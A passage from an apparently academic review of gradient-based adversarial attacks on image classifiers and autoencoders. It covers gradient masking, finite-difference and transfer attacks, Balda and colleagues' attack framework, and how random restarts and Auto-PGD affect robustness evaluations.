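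### A front end that misleads gradients

The main experiment of Boytsov and colleagues uses a fully differentiable model with no randomness. They put a small image-denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only this front end on PGD examples, for at most one epoch and with a very low learning rate. The front end barely changes the image. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 classifier and a budget of 8/255.

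| Attack | Without front end | With front end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps from each of five random starts | 0% | 88% |
| PGD with finite differences, 10 steps | 3% | 5% |
| PGD with the classifier's own gradient, bypassing the front end | not needed | 0% |

The last row shows that the front end gave no real protection and only masked the gradients.

The attack in the third row doesn't use backpropagation. The attacker picks a random group of five pixels, shifts them all up by a small amount a and then down by a, and measures the loss each time. If v is the direction of the shift, the estimated slope is

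(L(u + av) − L(u − av)) / (2a).

This equals the average slope along the line between the two points. Finite differences therefore smooth the loss too, but only along the direction of the probe. This may be why they worked where the gradient at a single point failed. Boytsov and colleagues didn't try gradients averaged over noisy pictures on this model, so it is unclear whether those would have worked as well.

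Finite differences are not a general replacement for gradients. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, accuracy was 53% under the finite-difference attack and 42% under ordinary PGD, as expected if the gradients are sound and the probes only add error. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, finite differences left about 60% accuracy with or without the front end, although the other attacks reduced it to nearly zero.

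Finite-difference attacks also fail against random ensembles. With three ResNet-18 models, each behind its own front end, accuracy was 64% under finite differences and 3% when the attacker bypassed the front ends. The two losses in each difference can come from different models, and the gap between the models is then probably much larger than the effect of the small shift in the input.

### Averaged gradients and transfer

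Attackers also average gradients over random noise to fool a model whose weights they don't know. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the losses of two accurate models have a similar broad shape but different local fluctuations. Averaging smooths the loss of the source model, which the attacker uses to compute gradients, and should cancel out the fluctuations specific to that model. In support of this, they found that the source model's averaged gradient aligned more closely with the target model's gradient as the number of noise draws increased.

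In a test on ImageNet, both attacks had a budget of 15 brightness levels and computed a hundred gradients. The averaged attack took five steps with 20 noisy copies each, and the plain attack took a hundred steps. Examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-152 in 50.1% of cases with the plain attack and in 80.6% with the averaged one.

The two attacks also differ in their number of steps, which might itself affect transfer. Wu and colleagues tested a plain five-step attack on a different random sample of images, and their results help separate the two effects.

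| Source and target | Plain, 5 steps | Plain, 100 steps | Averaged, 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7% | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 49.2% |

For these pairs, taking fewer steps without averaging lowered the success rate, so the gain must come from the averaging.

The noise had a standard deviation of 15 brightness levels, as large as the whole budget. With this much noise, the bound of 2βεr allows the attack to become much weaker against the source model, but an attacker who relies on transfer cares about the loss of a different model. The best noise level was about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161.

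Transfer depends on the source model's smoothness and on how similar its gradients are to those of other models. According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), adversarial training with a small budget makes the source model much smoother, and its examples transfer better. With a larger budget, the model gains little further smoothness, gradient similarity falls, and transfer gets worse again.

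Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, combine averaging with momentum. At each step, they compute the gradient at the current point and at 20 random neighbours. They subtract the point's own gradient from the neighbours' average and call the result the gradient variance, though it is not a variance in the statistical sense. They add this difference to the gradient at the next step. Adding it at the same step would give exactly the neighbours' average, so the method approximates the smoothed gradient with a delay of one step.

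They made examples from 1,000 ImageNet pictures on Inception v3, with ten steps and a budget of 16 levels.

| Model tested | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with variance tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 (the source) | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 43.6% | 71.7% |
| Inception v3, trained on examples from other models | 13.1% | 32.8% |

The success rate on the source model was already 100%, so it can't show whether averaging helps there. The comparison also isn't matched for computation, since variance tuning needs 21 gradients per step instead of one. Wang and He drew the neighbours from a region 1.5 times as wide as the budget. That width worked best against ordinary models, but success against the adversarially trained ones was still rising at that width. Using more than 20 neighbours made little difference.

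*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) describes an attack that looks for flat peaks, where the loss is high and the gradient is small. It also samples random neighbours at each step, and averages the gradients from several of them because the gradient from only one varies too much.

### Noise that stays in the perturbation

The attacker can also keep the noise from every step. In Langevin sampling, a Monte Carlo method, the update is

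η_(t+1) = Π(η_t + αg_t + √(2ατ) ξ_t),

where Π projects onto the budget, g_t is the gradient at the current point, ξ_t is fresh standard normal noise, and τ is a number called the temperature. With small steps and a long run, the attack visits each perturbation η with a probability density roughly proportional to exp(L(x + η)/τ).

Unlike evaluation noise, the noise in Langevin sampling is meant to produce a varied collection of perturbations, most of them with a high loss, instead of a single maximum. If two equally wide peaks differ in loss by 2τ, the attack spends about 7.4 times as long on the higher one. It can also leave a low peak, which an ordinary gradient attack with small steps cannot do.

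This variety lowers the loss of a typical sample. Near a peak where the loss is quadratic, the noise lowers the average loss by τ/2 per pixel value, whatever the curvature. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, even τ = 0.001 lowers it by about 1.5. An attacker who wants the strongest perturbation therefore has to reduce τ during the run or keep the best point visited.

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, argue that keeping the noise also moves the attack away from saddle points, where the gradient is zero although the loss still rises in some directions. They describe an idealised attack in continuous time, with an extra push near every saddle point, and call its result the best possible attack. But their proof only checks the conditions for a local maximum, so it doesn't rule out a higher maximum elsewhere.

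Attackers don't know where the saddle points are, so Haldar and Song propose random noise as a practical substitute for the push. When attackers process pictures in randomly chosen batches, the gradient for one picture normally doesn't depend on the others, so batching adds no noise to PGD's attack on that picture, although Haldar and Song suggest it does. PGD with sign steps also needs such noise less than an attack with raw gradients does, because its steps don't shrink near a saddle point.

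## One scheme and its settings

The attacks described so far use the same few operations but differ in step length and in how they use projection and handle the noise. Balda and colleagues combine these operations in Algorithm 1 and present FGSM, BIM, PGD and several other attacks as versions of it. FGSM is a version of Algorithm 1 and BIM nearly is, but PGD as Mądry and colleagues ran it is not.

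### Algorithm 1 line by line

The attacker supplies the clean input x, the model, the budget ε, the number of steps T and a noise radius for each step, written here as σ_1 to σ_T. For a loss L that the attacker wants to raise, the listing is:

1. Set η_1 = 0.
2. For t = 1 to T, carry out lines 3 to 5.
3. Draw a random vector ξ_t of size σ_t.
4. Compute g_t = ∇L(x + η_t + ξ_t) and find the step s_t that maximises s·g_t subject to ‖s‖_p ≤ ε/T.
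5. Set η_(t+1) = η_t + s_t.
6. Return η_T.

Line 3 of Algorithm 1 is the dithering. Line 4 uses the closed formula, so the step under the l_infinity-norm is (ε/T) sign(g_t). Line 5 leaves out the random vector, so all the noise in the algorithm is evaluation noise.

Line 6 contains the error noted earlier. It returns η_T, which leaves out the last step, so a one-step attack would return zero and a ten-step attack could use only 90% of its budget. The correct output is η_(T+1). The paper's description of its experiments supports this reading, because it describes the perturbation as the sum of all T steps. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Balda Cañizares, 2019), the first author's dissertation, repeats the error.

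The listing doesn't specify how to draw the random vector, and the text allows any distribution. The noisy point can fall outside the budget. Late in the attack, η_t can be almost ε away from the clean input, so with noise of size ε, the gradient may be computed at a point almost 2ε away. The listing also omits clipping to valid pixel values, which an attack on real image files needs.

Balda and colleagues place other attacks in this scheme by giving each one a loss and up to two ticks, one for "iterative" and one for "dithering". FGSM has neither tick, BIM and DeepFool have only the first, and PGD, targeted attacks and the paper's own method have both. The ticks are a coarse description. They don't show, for example, that the ensemble attack of Tramèr and colleagues differs from the others by taking its gradients from models other than the target. The 2018 paper lists this attack as iterative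 without dithering, but Balda Cañizares later lists it as dithered without iteration.

### A wider template

A template with a few more settings covers all these attacks:

1. Start with η = 0, or with retained noise r.
2. Draw evaluation noise ξ, if any, and compute g = ∇L(x + η + ξ).
3. Add to η the step of size α that maximises s·g, then project η onto the budget.
4. Repeat points 2 and 3 until T steps are complete.
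5. Restart from point 1 as often as desired, and keep the best result.

Langevin sampling needs one more setting, for the noise retained at every step. Algorithm 1 retains no noise, uses no projection or restarts, and sets α = ε/T. The table lists each attack's settings under the l_infinity-norm, except for DeepFool, which also works with other norms.

| Attack | Loss | Steps | Step size | Projection | Retained noise | Evaluation noise |
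| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | cross-entropy | 1 | ε | not needed | none | none |
| R+FGSM | cross-entropy | 1 | ε/2 | not needed | random signs times ε/2 | none |
| BIM | cross-entropy | T | α | clipping | none | none |
| PGD as published | cross-entropy | T | α | clipping | uniform, radius ε, at the start | none |
| "PGD" in Algorithm 1 | cross-entropy | T | ε/T | none | none | radius ε, first step only |
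| Targeted attacks | score gap to the target class | free | free | free | free | free |
| DeepFool | score gap to the nearest class | until the label changes | M/‖g‖_q | none | none | none |
| The authors' own attack | margin | T | ε/T | none | none | σ_1 to σ_T |

The table has no column for restarts because every attack with noise can use them. Without noise, a second run of the same attack on the same model repeats the first.

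### How well the known attacks fit

Once its output line is corrected, Algorithm 1 with T = 1, no noise and the cross-entropy as L gives ε sign(g), which is exactly the FGSM perturbation.

BIM fits Algorithm 1 except for its step size and clipping. With the number of steps Kurakin and colleagues used for budgets up to 16 brightness levels, Algorithm 1 would move each pixel value by 0.8 levels per step, while BIM moves it by one. The version of I-FGSM with steps of ε/T and no clipping to the budget fits without adjustment.

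For PGD, Balda and colleagues set σ_1 = ε and all later noise to zero. This differs from the attack of Mądry and colleagues in three ways: the noise doesn't stay in the perturbation, the steps have size ε/T, and there is no projection. The first difference matters most. A PGD run starts up to ε from the clean value in every pixel and continues from there. In Algorithm 1, the noise can influence only the first step, so every pixel is within ε/T of its clean value after that step. With ten steps in total, two runs can differ by at most 0.2ε in any pixel after the first step, whereas two random starts of PGD can differ by 2ε. No choice of the radii σ_t removes this difference, because line 5 never adds the noise to η.

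For the same reason, R+FGSM does not fit the scheme, although the dissertation adds it to the list of special cases with a tick for dithering only. If T = 1 and σ_1 = ε/2, Algorithm 1 computes the same gradient as R+FGSM but then moves every pixel by ε from its clean value, whereas R+FGSM changes only about half of the pixels.

DeepFool steps in the same direction as the scheme, but the length of each step is the distance to the linearised boundary, regardless of the budget. It stops when the label changes, and the total perturbation can exceed any given ε. The 2018 paper relates DeepFool to the framework in two ways. The first is through the reverse problem, where the attacker minimises the size of the perturbation. Its solution gives DeepFool's result without the iteration. The second is that each DeepFool iteration fits the framework after a change of loss. The dissertation's list of special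 cases uses the reverse problem.

To make the attack targeted, the attacker only needs to change the loss, replacing the highest-scoring incorrect class in the margin with a fixed target class.

### What other papers call BIM and PGD

Other researchers also use these names loosely. Kurakin and colleagues describe Mądry and colleagues' attack as BIM starting from a random point within the budget, which agrees with the table. But *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that iterative FGSM is also called PGD, because clipping is a projection. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) uses the heading "PGD or BIM" for a single attack that starts at the clean picture.

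Some papers distinguish PGD from BIM by its projection instead of its random start. According to *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), PGD differs from BIM mainly because it projects the result back into the budget at each iteration. In *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark for attacks on tabular data, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) give PGD a random start but also describe BIM as lacking an explicit projection. But their formula for BIM clips after every step. Under an l_infinity budget, clipping is the projection, so projection can't distinguish the two attacks. Sofer and colleagues accordingly define BIM as sign steps followed by projection.

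*Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) lists random noise and clamping at every iteration as the differences between PGD and iterative FGSM. That is correct if iterative FGSM means steps of ε/T. The same paper shows how settings can be reused along with a method's name. It uses 40 steps of 0.01, as Mądry and colleagues did on MNIST, but with a budget of 0.03 instead of 0.3, so the total step length is 13 times the budget instead of 1.3 times.

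Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe a PGD function with an optional random start. Two people who ran "PGD" from this library may therefore have run different attacks. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues ask users to report the library's version number and the value of every attack parameter, which would show whether the attacks differed. The report's formula for FGSM should be read with care because it omits the sign function.

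### Two losses of a single pixel

Two small examples show how much these settings can matter. In both, η is the change to one pixel, ε = 0.1, L(0) = 0, and the attacker takes five steps of 0.02. All noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. PGD clips η to stay within the budget, which the other attacks can't exceed.

In the first example, the slope of the loss is −1 for |η| below 0.01 and +1 elsewhere. The loss has a small peak of 0.01 at η = −0.01 and reaches its maximum of 0.08 at η = 0.1. The gradient at the clean value points away from that maximum.

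| Attack | Final η | Average final loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| BIM | −0.02 | 0 |
| Evaluation noise at the first step | 0.1 in 90% of runs, otherwise −0.02 | 0.072 |
| Evaluation noise at every step | 0.1 in 59% of runs | 0.060 |
| PGD as published | 0.1 in 45% of runs, otherwise between −0.03 and 0.01 | 0.036 |

FGSM takes its full step in the direction of the misleading gradient, which lowers the loss. BIM steps to −0.02, where the slope is +1, then steps back to 0, and keeps alternating between these two points.

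If the attacker adds evaluation noise only at the first step, it computes the slope at a random point, which lies outside the misleading band 90% of the time. In that case, the first step moves the pixel to 0.02, and the remaining four steps follow correct gradients to 0.1. If the attacker adds noise at every step, each of the five slopes has a 10% chance of being computed inside the band, so all five are correct in only 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of runs. A single wrong slope leaves the pixel at 0.06 instead of 0.1.

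PGD reaches the maximum only if it starts to the right of the band, which happens in 45% of runs. A run that starts on the left climbs towards the small peak at −0.01, enters the band and turns back.

In this setting, Algorithm 1's version of PGD looks twice as reliable as the real one, but the advantage depends on the step size. With 20 steps of 0.005, the first step ends at 0.005 at best, still inside the band. The attacker then follows the misleading gradient back and never reaches 0.1. Evaluation noise at every step still gives an average loss of about 0.06, and PGD still succeeds in 45% of runs. Longer steps help PGD. With five steps of 0.04, some runs from the left jump over the band, and the share that reaches 0.1 rises to 70%.

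In the second example, the slope is −1 for η below 0.04 and +3 above it. The loss is 0.1 at the left edge of the budget and 0.14 at the right edge. Following the gradient at the clean value leads to the left edge, which raises the loss, but less than the right edge would.

| Attack | Final η | Average final loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM and BIM | −0.1 | 0.100 |
| Evaluation noise at the first step | −0.1 in 70% of runs, −0.06 in 30% | 0.088 |
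| Evaluation noise at every step | −0.1 in 50% of runs, 0.1 in 2.5% | 0.068 |
| PGD as published | 0.1 in 30% of runs, otherwise between −0.1 and −0.06 | 0.108 |

Noise at the first step can now only hurt the attack. In 30% of runs, the random point lies above 0.04, and the attacker steps to 0.02. The slope there is −1, so the remaining four steps go left and end at −0.06, short of the edge.

PGD keeps its random start. If the pixel begins above 0.04, it stays on the steep side and climbs to 0.1. With evaluation noise at every step, the pixel can also reach 0.1, but only if all five readings point to the right. The chance that a reading does so rises from 0.3 at the first step to 0.7 at the fifth as the pixel moves, so the chance that all five do is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 2.5%.

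Evaluation noise at the start therefore helps when the misleading region is narrow enough to leave in one step, while retained noise helps when a higher peak has its own wide slope that the clean input isn't on. How often trained networks resemble either example has to be measured.

### Classification experiments

Balda and colleagues tested their attack on four image classifiers under an l_infinity budget. For MNIST digits, they used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10 images, they used Network in Network and a 40-layer DenseNet.

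The paper's own attacks are all based on the margin. In the experiments, "Algorithm 1" takes one step and "Algorithm 1-T" takes T steps. "Algorithm 2" is a variant that needs less computation because it lowers the score of the predicted class without using the scores of the other classes. The comparison also included FGSM, the altered PGD, DeepFool with at most 50 iterations, and random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by ε.

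The results are curves of the fooling ratio against ε. The dissertation gives these curves for one, five and ten steps, with ε up to 0.1 for the fully connected network, 0.2 for LeNet-5, 0.03 for Network in Network and 0.01 for DenseNet. Algorithm 1-T fooled the networks more often than DeepFool and PGD. Among the one-step attacks, Algorithm 1 beat FGSM, and Algorithm 2 performed about as well as FGSM. The gap between iterative and one-step attacks was small for the fully connected network and for Network in Network.

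The comparison with DeepFool is imperfect because DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while Algorithm 1-T keeps the perturbation within a fixed bound ε. DeepFool can also stop at a perturbation slightly larger than ε when another one within ε would have changed the label.

The win over PGD may have more than one cause. Algorithm 1-T increases the negative of the margin, whereas PGD increases the cross-entropy. The noise may also differ, since the paper gives PGD's radii but not those of its own attack. The paper also doesn't give the number of PGD steps, except that there was more than one.

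The loss alone can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 and two rivals, A and B, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The scores before the softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities, are linear in two pixels. Relative to the true class, A's score has gradient (2, 1) and B's has gradient (1, −3). To raise the cross-entropy, the attacker follows the rivals' gradients weighted by their probabilities:

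0.3 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (1, −3) = (0.8, −0.3).

The sign step is therefore ε(1, −1). The margin concerns only A, the stronger rival, and its sign step is ε(1, 1).

A's score trails the true class's by ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.51, and B's trails by ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. With ε = 0.2, the margin step raises A's score relative to the true class's by 0.6, so A overtakes the true class. The cross-entropy step raises A's relative score by 0.2 and B's by 0.8, so both still trail and the model still classifies the input correctly. With other numbers, the cross-entropy step can cause a misclassification when the margin step doesn't, for example if B trails by only 0.6 and ε is 0.16.

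Balda and colleagues' one-step results suggest that the loss mattered in their experiments too. Algorithm 1 fooled the classifier on more images than FGSM did, and if it ran without noise, the two attacks differed only in their loss.

The two papers and the dissertation report no pair of runs that differ only in noise. The clearest hint comes from Balda and colleagues' earlier paper on convex programming, which describes the same iterative attack without dithering. That attack already outperformed DeepFool, on the same types of network and with identical figures in the paper's robustness table, so noise is not needed to explain the result. A direct test would be to run Algorithm 1-T twice with the same margin loss and number of steps, once with all radii at zero. Testing the claim about PGD would also require running the published PGD with the margin loss.

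Balda and colleagues write that PGD may still be the better choice for adversarial training, because training on PGD examples was the best defence known at the time.

### The robustness measures

The paper also compares three measures of a classifier's robustness. The first, from the DeepFool paper, is the average ratio of the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label to the size of the picture, ‖x‖_p. The second is the linearised threshold M/‖g‖_q, averaged over the test set. The third is the smallest ε at which DeepFool fools the network on more than 99% of pictures. All three use the l_infinity-norm.

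| Network | Test error | Relative perturbation | Linearised threshold | ε for 99% fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The three measures rank the networks in the same order, with LeNet-5 the most robust and DenseNet the least. This is encouraging for the linearised threshold, which can be computed without running an attack. But four networks are a small sample, and the largest differences are between the two datasets. Each dataset has only two networks, so the ranking within it is a single comparison.

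The linearised threshold and the relative perturbation agree less well in size than in order. The threshold is 79% to 94% of the relative perturbation on MNIST, but only a third of it on CIFAR-10. The two measures need not be equal because they have different denominators, but their ratio would vary less between the datasets if the linearisation were equally accurate on both.

Networks with lower test error were not always more robust. LeNet-5 was more accurate and more robust than the fully connected network, but DenseNet was more accurate and less robust than Network in Network.

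### Regression experiments

The same listing works for models that output pictures instead of classes when L is the squared error. Balda and colleagues tested it on two autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and on a third network that coloured grey photographs from STL-10, another image collection. One autoencoder compressed MNIST digits by 96% and the other compressed CIFAR-10 pictures by 50%. The researchers measured output quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, averaged over 20 random pictures per dataset.

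On the MNIST autoencoder, repeating the linearisation made the attack stronger, but a one-step method that uses the whole Jacobian performed comparably to the iterative attacks under both the l_2-norm and the l_infinity-norm. That method maximises ‖Jη‖_2, the first-order change in the output, so it doesn't need noise to escape a zero gradient. Under the l_infinity-norm this maximisation is NP-hard, so the method used a greedy approximation that chooses the sign of one pixel at a time.

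For the CIFAR-10 autoencoder, they changed line 4 so that each step alters a single pixel by up to ε. The attacker picks the pixel whose colour channels have the largest sum of absolute gradients. The attacker can also exclude pixels that have already changed, because a pixel chosen twice could exceed the budget. Changing one pixel did little damage, but changing a hundred, about a tenth of the picture, lowered the output quality much more than random changes to a hundred pixels did.

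The colouring network, where iteration gave the drop of more than 10 decibels mentioned earlier, was the most vulnerable of the three. Balda Cañizares later added YOLO, a network that finds objects in photographs. Attacks with five and ten steps severely degraded its detections.

The 10 decibels may overstate the benefit of fresh gradients alone. If the attacker uses the model's own output as the correct colours, the first useful gradient depends on a random perturbation, and a one-step attack must use its whole budget in that partly random direction. The later steps of an iterative attack correct for the curvature of the loss, but they also turn the perturbation away from its random start, as in power iteration. Comparing the iterative attack with the most damaging of several one-step runs from different random points would help to separate the two effects.

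## Many restarts and what they find

Restarts give a PGD attacker several chances to find a high local maximum of the loss, since only the best run for each input counts. In papers, "five restarts" usually means five runs in total, including the first. R runs of T steps require R × T gradient computations.

If each run succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, all R runs fail with probability (1 − s)^R. At least one succeeds with probability

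1 − (1 − s)^R.

In the first one-pixel example of the previous section, the published PGD reached the maximum in 45% of runs. At least one of five independent runs would reach it with probability 1 − 0.55^5 ≈ 95%.

### Why restarts gain less on real inputs

The formula is exact for one input if the model is deterministic and the attacker draws the starting points independently. But the attacker doesn't know s, which differs from input to input. The success rate on a test set averages s over many inputs, and putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer.

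Suppose that s, the chance that one run fools the model on a given picture, is 1 for 40% of the pictures, 0.5 for another 10%, and 0 for the remaining half. One run fools the model on 45% of the pictures. Five runs fool it on 40% + 10% × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 49.7%, far below the 95% expected if s were 0.45 for every picture, and more runs can't raise the total above 50%. A picture that survives one run is also more likely to survive the next. Of the pictures that survive the first run, 91% have s = 0, so a second run fools the model on only 4.5% of the survivors.

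If R restarts all fail on one input, we can rule out, at the 95% confidence level, any chance s of a single restart succeeding for which (1 − s)^R is below 0.05. Five failures rule out only values above 0.45. For large R the limit is about 3/R, so 10,000 failures rule out values above 0.0003. Even that doesn't prove that the input has no adversarial example, because there may be one that the attack reaches from very few starting points or none.

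Restarts also help little if all runs end with nearly the same loss. If the final losses are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and even the best of a hundred is only 2.5 above it.

### Distant maxima with similar losses

Mądry and colleagues measured this spread in the experiments mentioned earlier, where repeated runs ended at distant maxima with similar losses. They ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, starting from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. For each picture and network, the final losses contained no outliers. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

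From this they argued that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much better maxima than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist, but expected first-order methods to have trouble finding them. They compared this with cryptography, where a system only has to resist adversaries with limited computing power. Durgule still cites the argument in 2026.

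The evidence is strong for the pictures tested: 100,000 runs without an outlier mean that fewer than about 0.003% of starting points lead to one. But the study covers only a few pictures and the group's own networks. Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label. With two classes, the decision boundary is at a cross-entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so the model is right at a loss of 0.68 and wrong at 0.70. For a picture near the boundary, runs can therefore end in different labels even when their losses differ too little to notice in a histogram.

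### Models that needed thousands of restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied networks for which an attack from a single start gave badly misleading results. They tested three training methods that constrain the logits, the class scores before the softmax. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two clean pictures, and adversarial logit pairing does the same for a clean picture and its adversarial version.

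The table shows the accuracy of MNIST networks on 1,000 test images under attack with a budget of 0.3. The first attack uses the default settings, the second takes more and larger steps, and the third repeats the second from 10,000 random starting points.

| Training method | 1 start, 40 steps of 0.01 | 1 start, 200 steps of 0.2 | 10,000 starts, 200 steps of 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
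| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Better step settings lowered the attacked accuracy of the network trained with logit squeezing by 32 percentage points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. The network's clean accuracy was 98.8%, so about 39.5% of the correctly classified pictures survived one tuned run. If every picture had the same chance s of surviving a run, five runs would have left an accuracy of about 1%. But 10,000 runs left 5%, so s must have varied widely between pictures.

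Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual pictures for the network trained with clean logit pairing. On some pictures, only a few starting points led to a loss above −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30. Above that value the network must be wrong, because the true class has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine classes must have a probability above 0.1. Plots of the loss around the input showed many local maxima, which would explain why the starting point mattered so much. An attacker therefore can't assume that every defence will produce the narrow distributions that Mądry and colleagues found, which are a property of the networks they studied.

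Restarts also lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network, from 92.7% with one tuned start to 88.0% with 10,000 starts, which took two million gradients per picture. The accuracy of the network that combined adversarial training with logit pairing fell further, from 93.8% to 85.7%, which reversed the ranking of the two. When half of the training pictures were clean, however, the network with logit pairing stayed ahead.

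On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels, better step settings caused most of the drop in accuracy. They cut the accuracy of a network trained with logit squeezing from 27.0% to 7.0%, and a hundred restarts then cut it to 1.7%. The same two changes cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 16.0% to 7.6% and then to 6.7%.

Random starts were more effective than SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by finite differences from random probes, against the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA for 200 steps with 8,192 samples each, or about 1.6 million samples per picture, and the network was still 54.1% accurate. They ran SPSA only once per picture, so restarts might have strengthened it too.

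### Auto-PGD and the value of a few restarts

The best step size differs from model to model, and few researchers search for it. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, adjusts it during the run:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget.
2. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since.
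3. After halving, continue from the best point so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps, so the attacker explores with long steps at first and then searches more and more locally. On the one-pixel loss η − 50η², fixed steps of 0.0031 kept jumping back and forth across the peak. Halving the step size would let the attacker close in on it.

Auto-PGD also uses momentum. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from x_t, the next point is

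x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + 0.75(z − x_t) + 0.25(x_t − x_(t−1))).

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss and five runs of 100 steps each. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Averaged over all models, it reduced accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often ranked first among the six. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, on which fixed steps of 2ε did best. Croce and Hein liken such long steps to an informed random search.

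Their paper also gives Auto-PGD's results for a single run, which shows how much four more runs add. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the extra runs lowered accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.31 percentage points. The table compares some of these models with others. Carmon2019 is a network trained adversarially with extra unlabelled images.

| Model | Auto-PGD, 1 run | Auto-PGD, 5 runs | AutoAttack |
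| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 61.74% | 61.47% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 89.40% | 88.50% |
| Feature-scattering training, CIFAR-10 | 64.42% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.38% | 18.50% |
| Modified training loss, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 85.58% | 0.00% |

On well-trained robust models, a few restarts barely lower accuracy, though they lower it somewhat more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On the last three models, whose losses mislead gradient attacks, restarts lower accuracy by 2 to 8 points, but the measured accuracy is still far too high. Changing the attack works much better on these models. Croce and Hein reduced accuracy on the model in the last row to 0% by replacing the cross-entropy with a targeted version of their DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences that doesn't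 change when all the logits are rescaled. If a few restarts lower accuracy by several points, the evaluator should therefore suspect the gradients or the loss rather than simply add more restarts.

The same results bear on the claim that PGD is universal. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD improved on the best plain PGD by only 0.27 points, which is consistent with the claim. On their MNIST network, accuracy was 90.75% under the best plain PGD, 89.40% under Auto-PGD, and 88.56% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Plain PGD therefore missed better perturbations on MNIST, and Auto-PGD, which is also a first-order attack, found some of them.

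### Running in circles

With a fixed step size, many PGD runs on robust inputs eventually repeat themselves exactly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses this to save computation. Its "PGD" starts at zero perturbation instead of a random point, so it is BIM in the terms used here.

A run can return to exactly the same perturbation because each pixel's change has few possible values. If the attacker starts at zero and takes sign steps of ε/4, every pixel's change is one of nine multiples of ε/4 between −ε and ε, apart from a few extra values where the attacker clips to the valid brightness range. The next step depends only on the current perturbation, so once a run returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same cycle forever.

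This often happens when the loss keeps rising towards a point outside the budget. Suppose one pixel is already at its limit ε, and the best value of a second pixel lies between two multiples of ε/4. Clipping keeps the first pixel at the limit, while the second steps over its best value, steps back, and repeats. Doldo and colleagues often saw these two-step cycles. Cycles of four or more steps were more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. All the cycles they saw were on the boundary of the budget.

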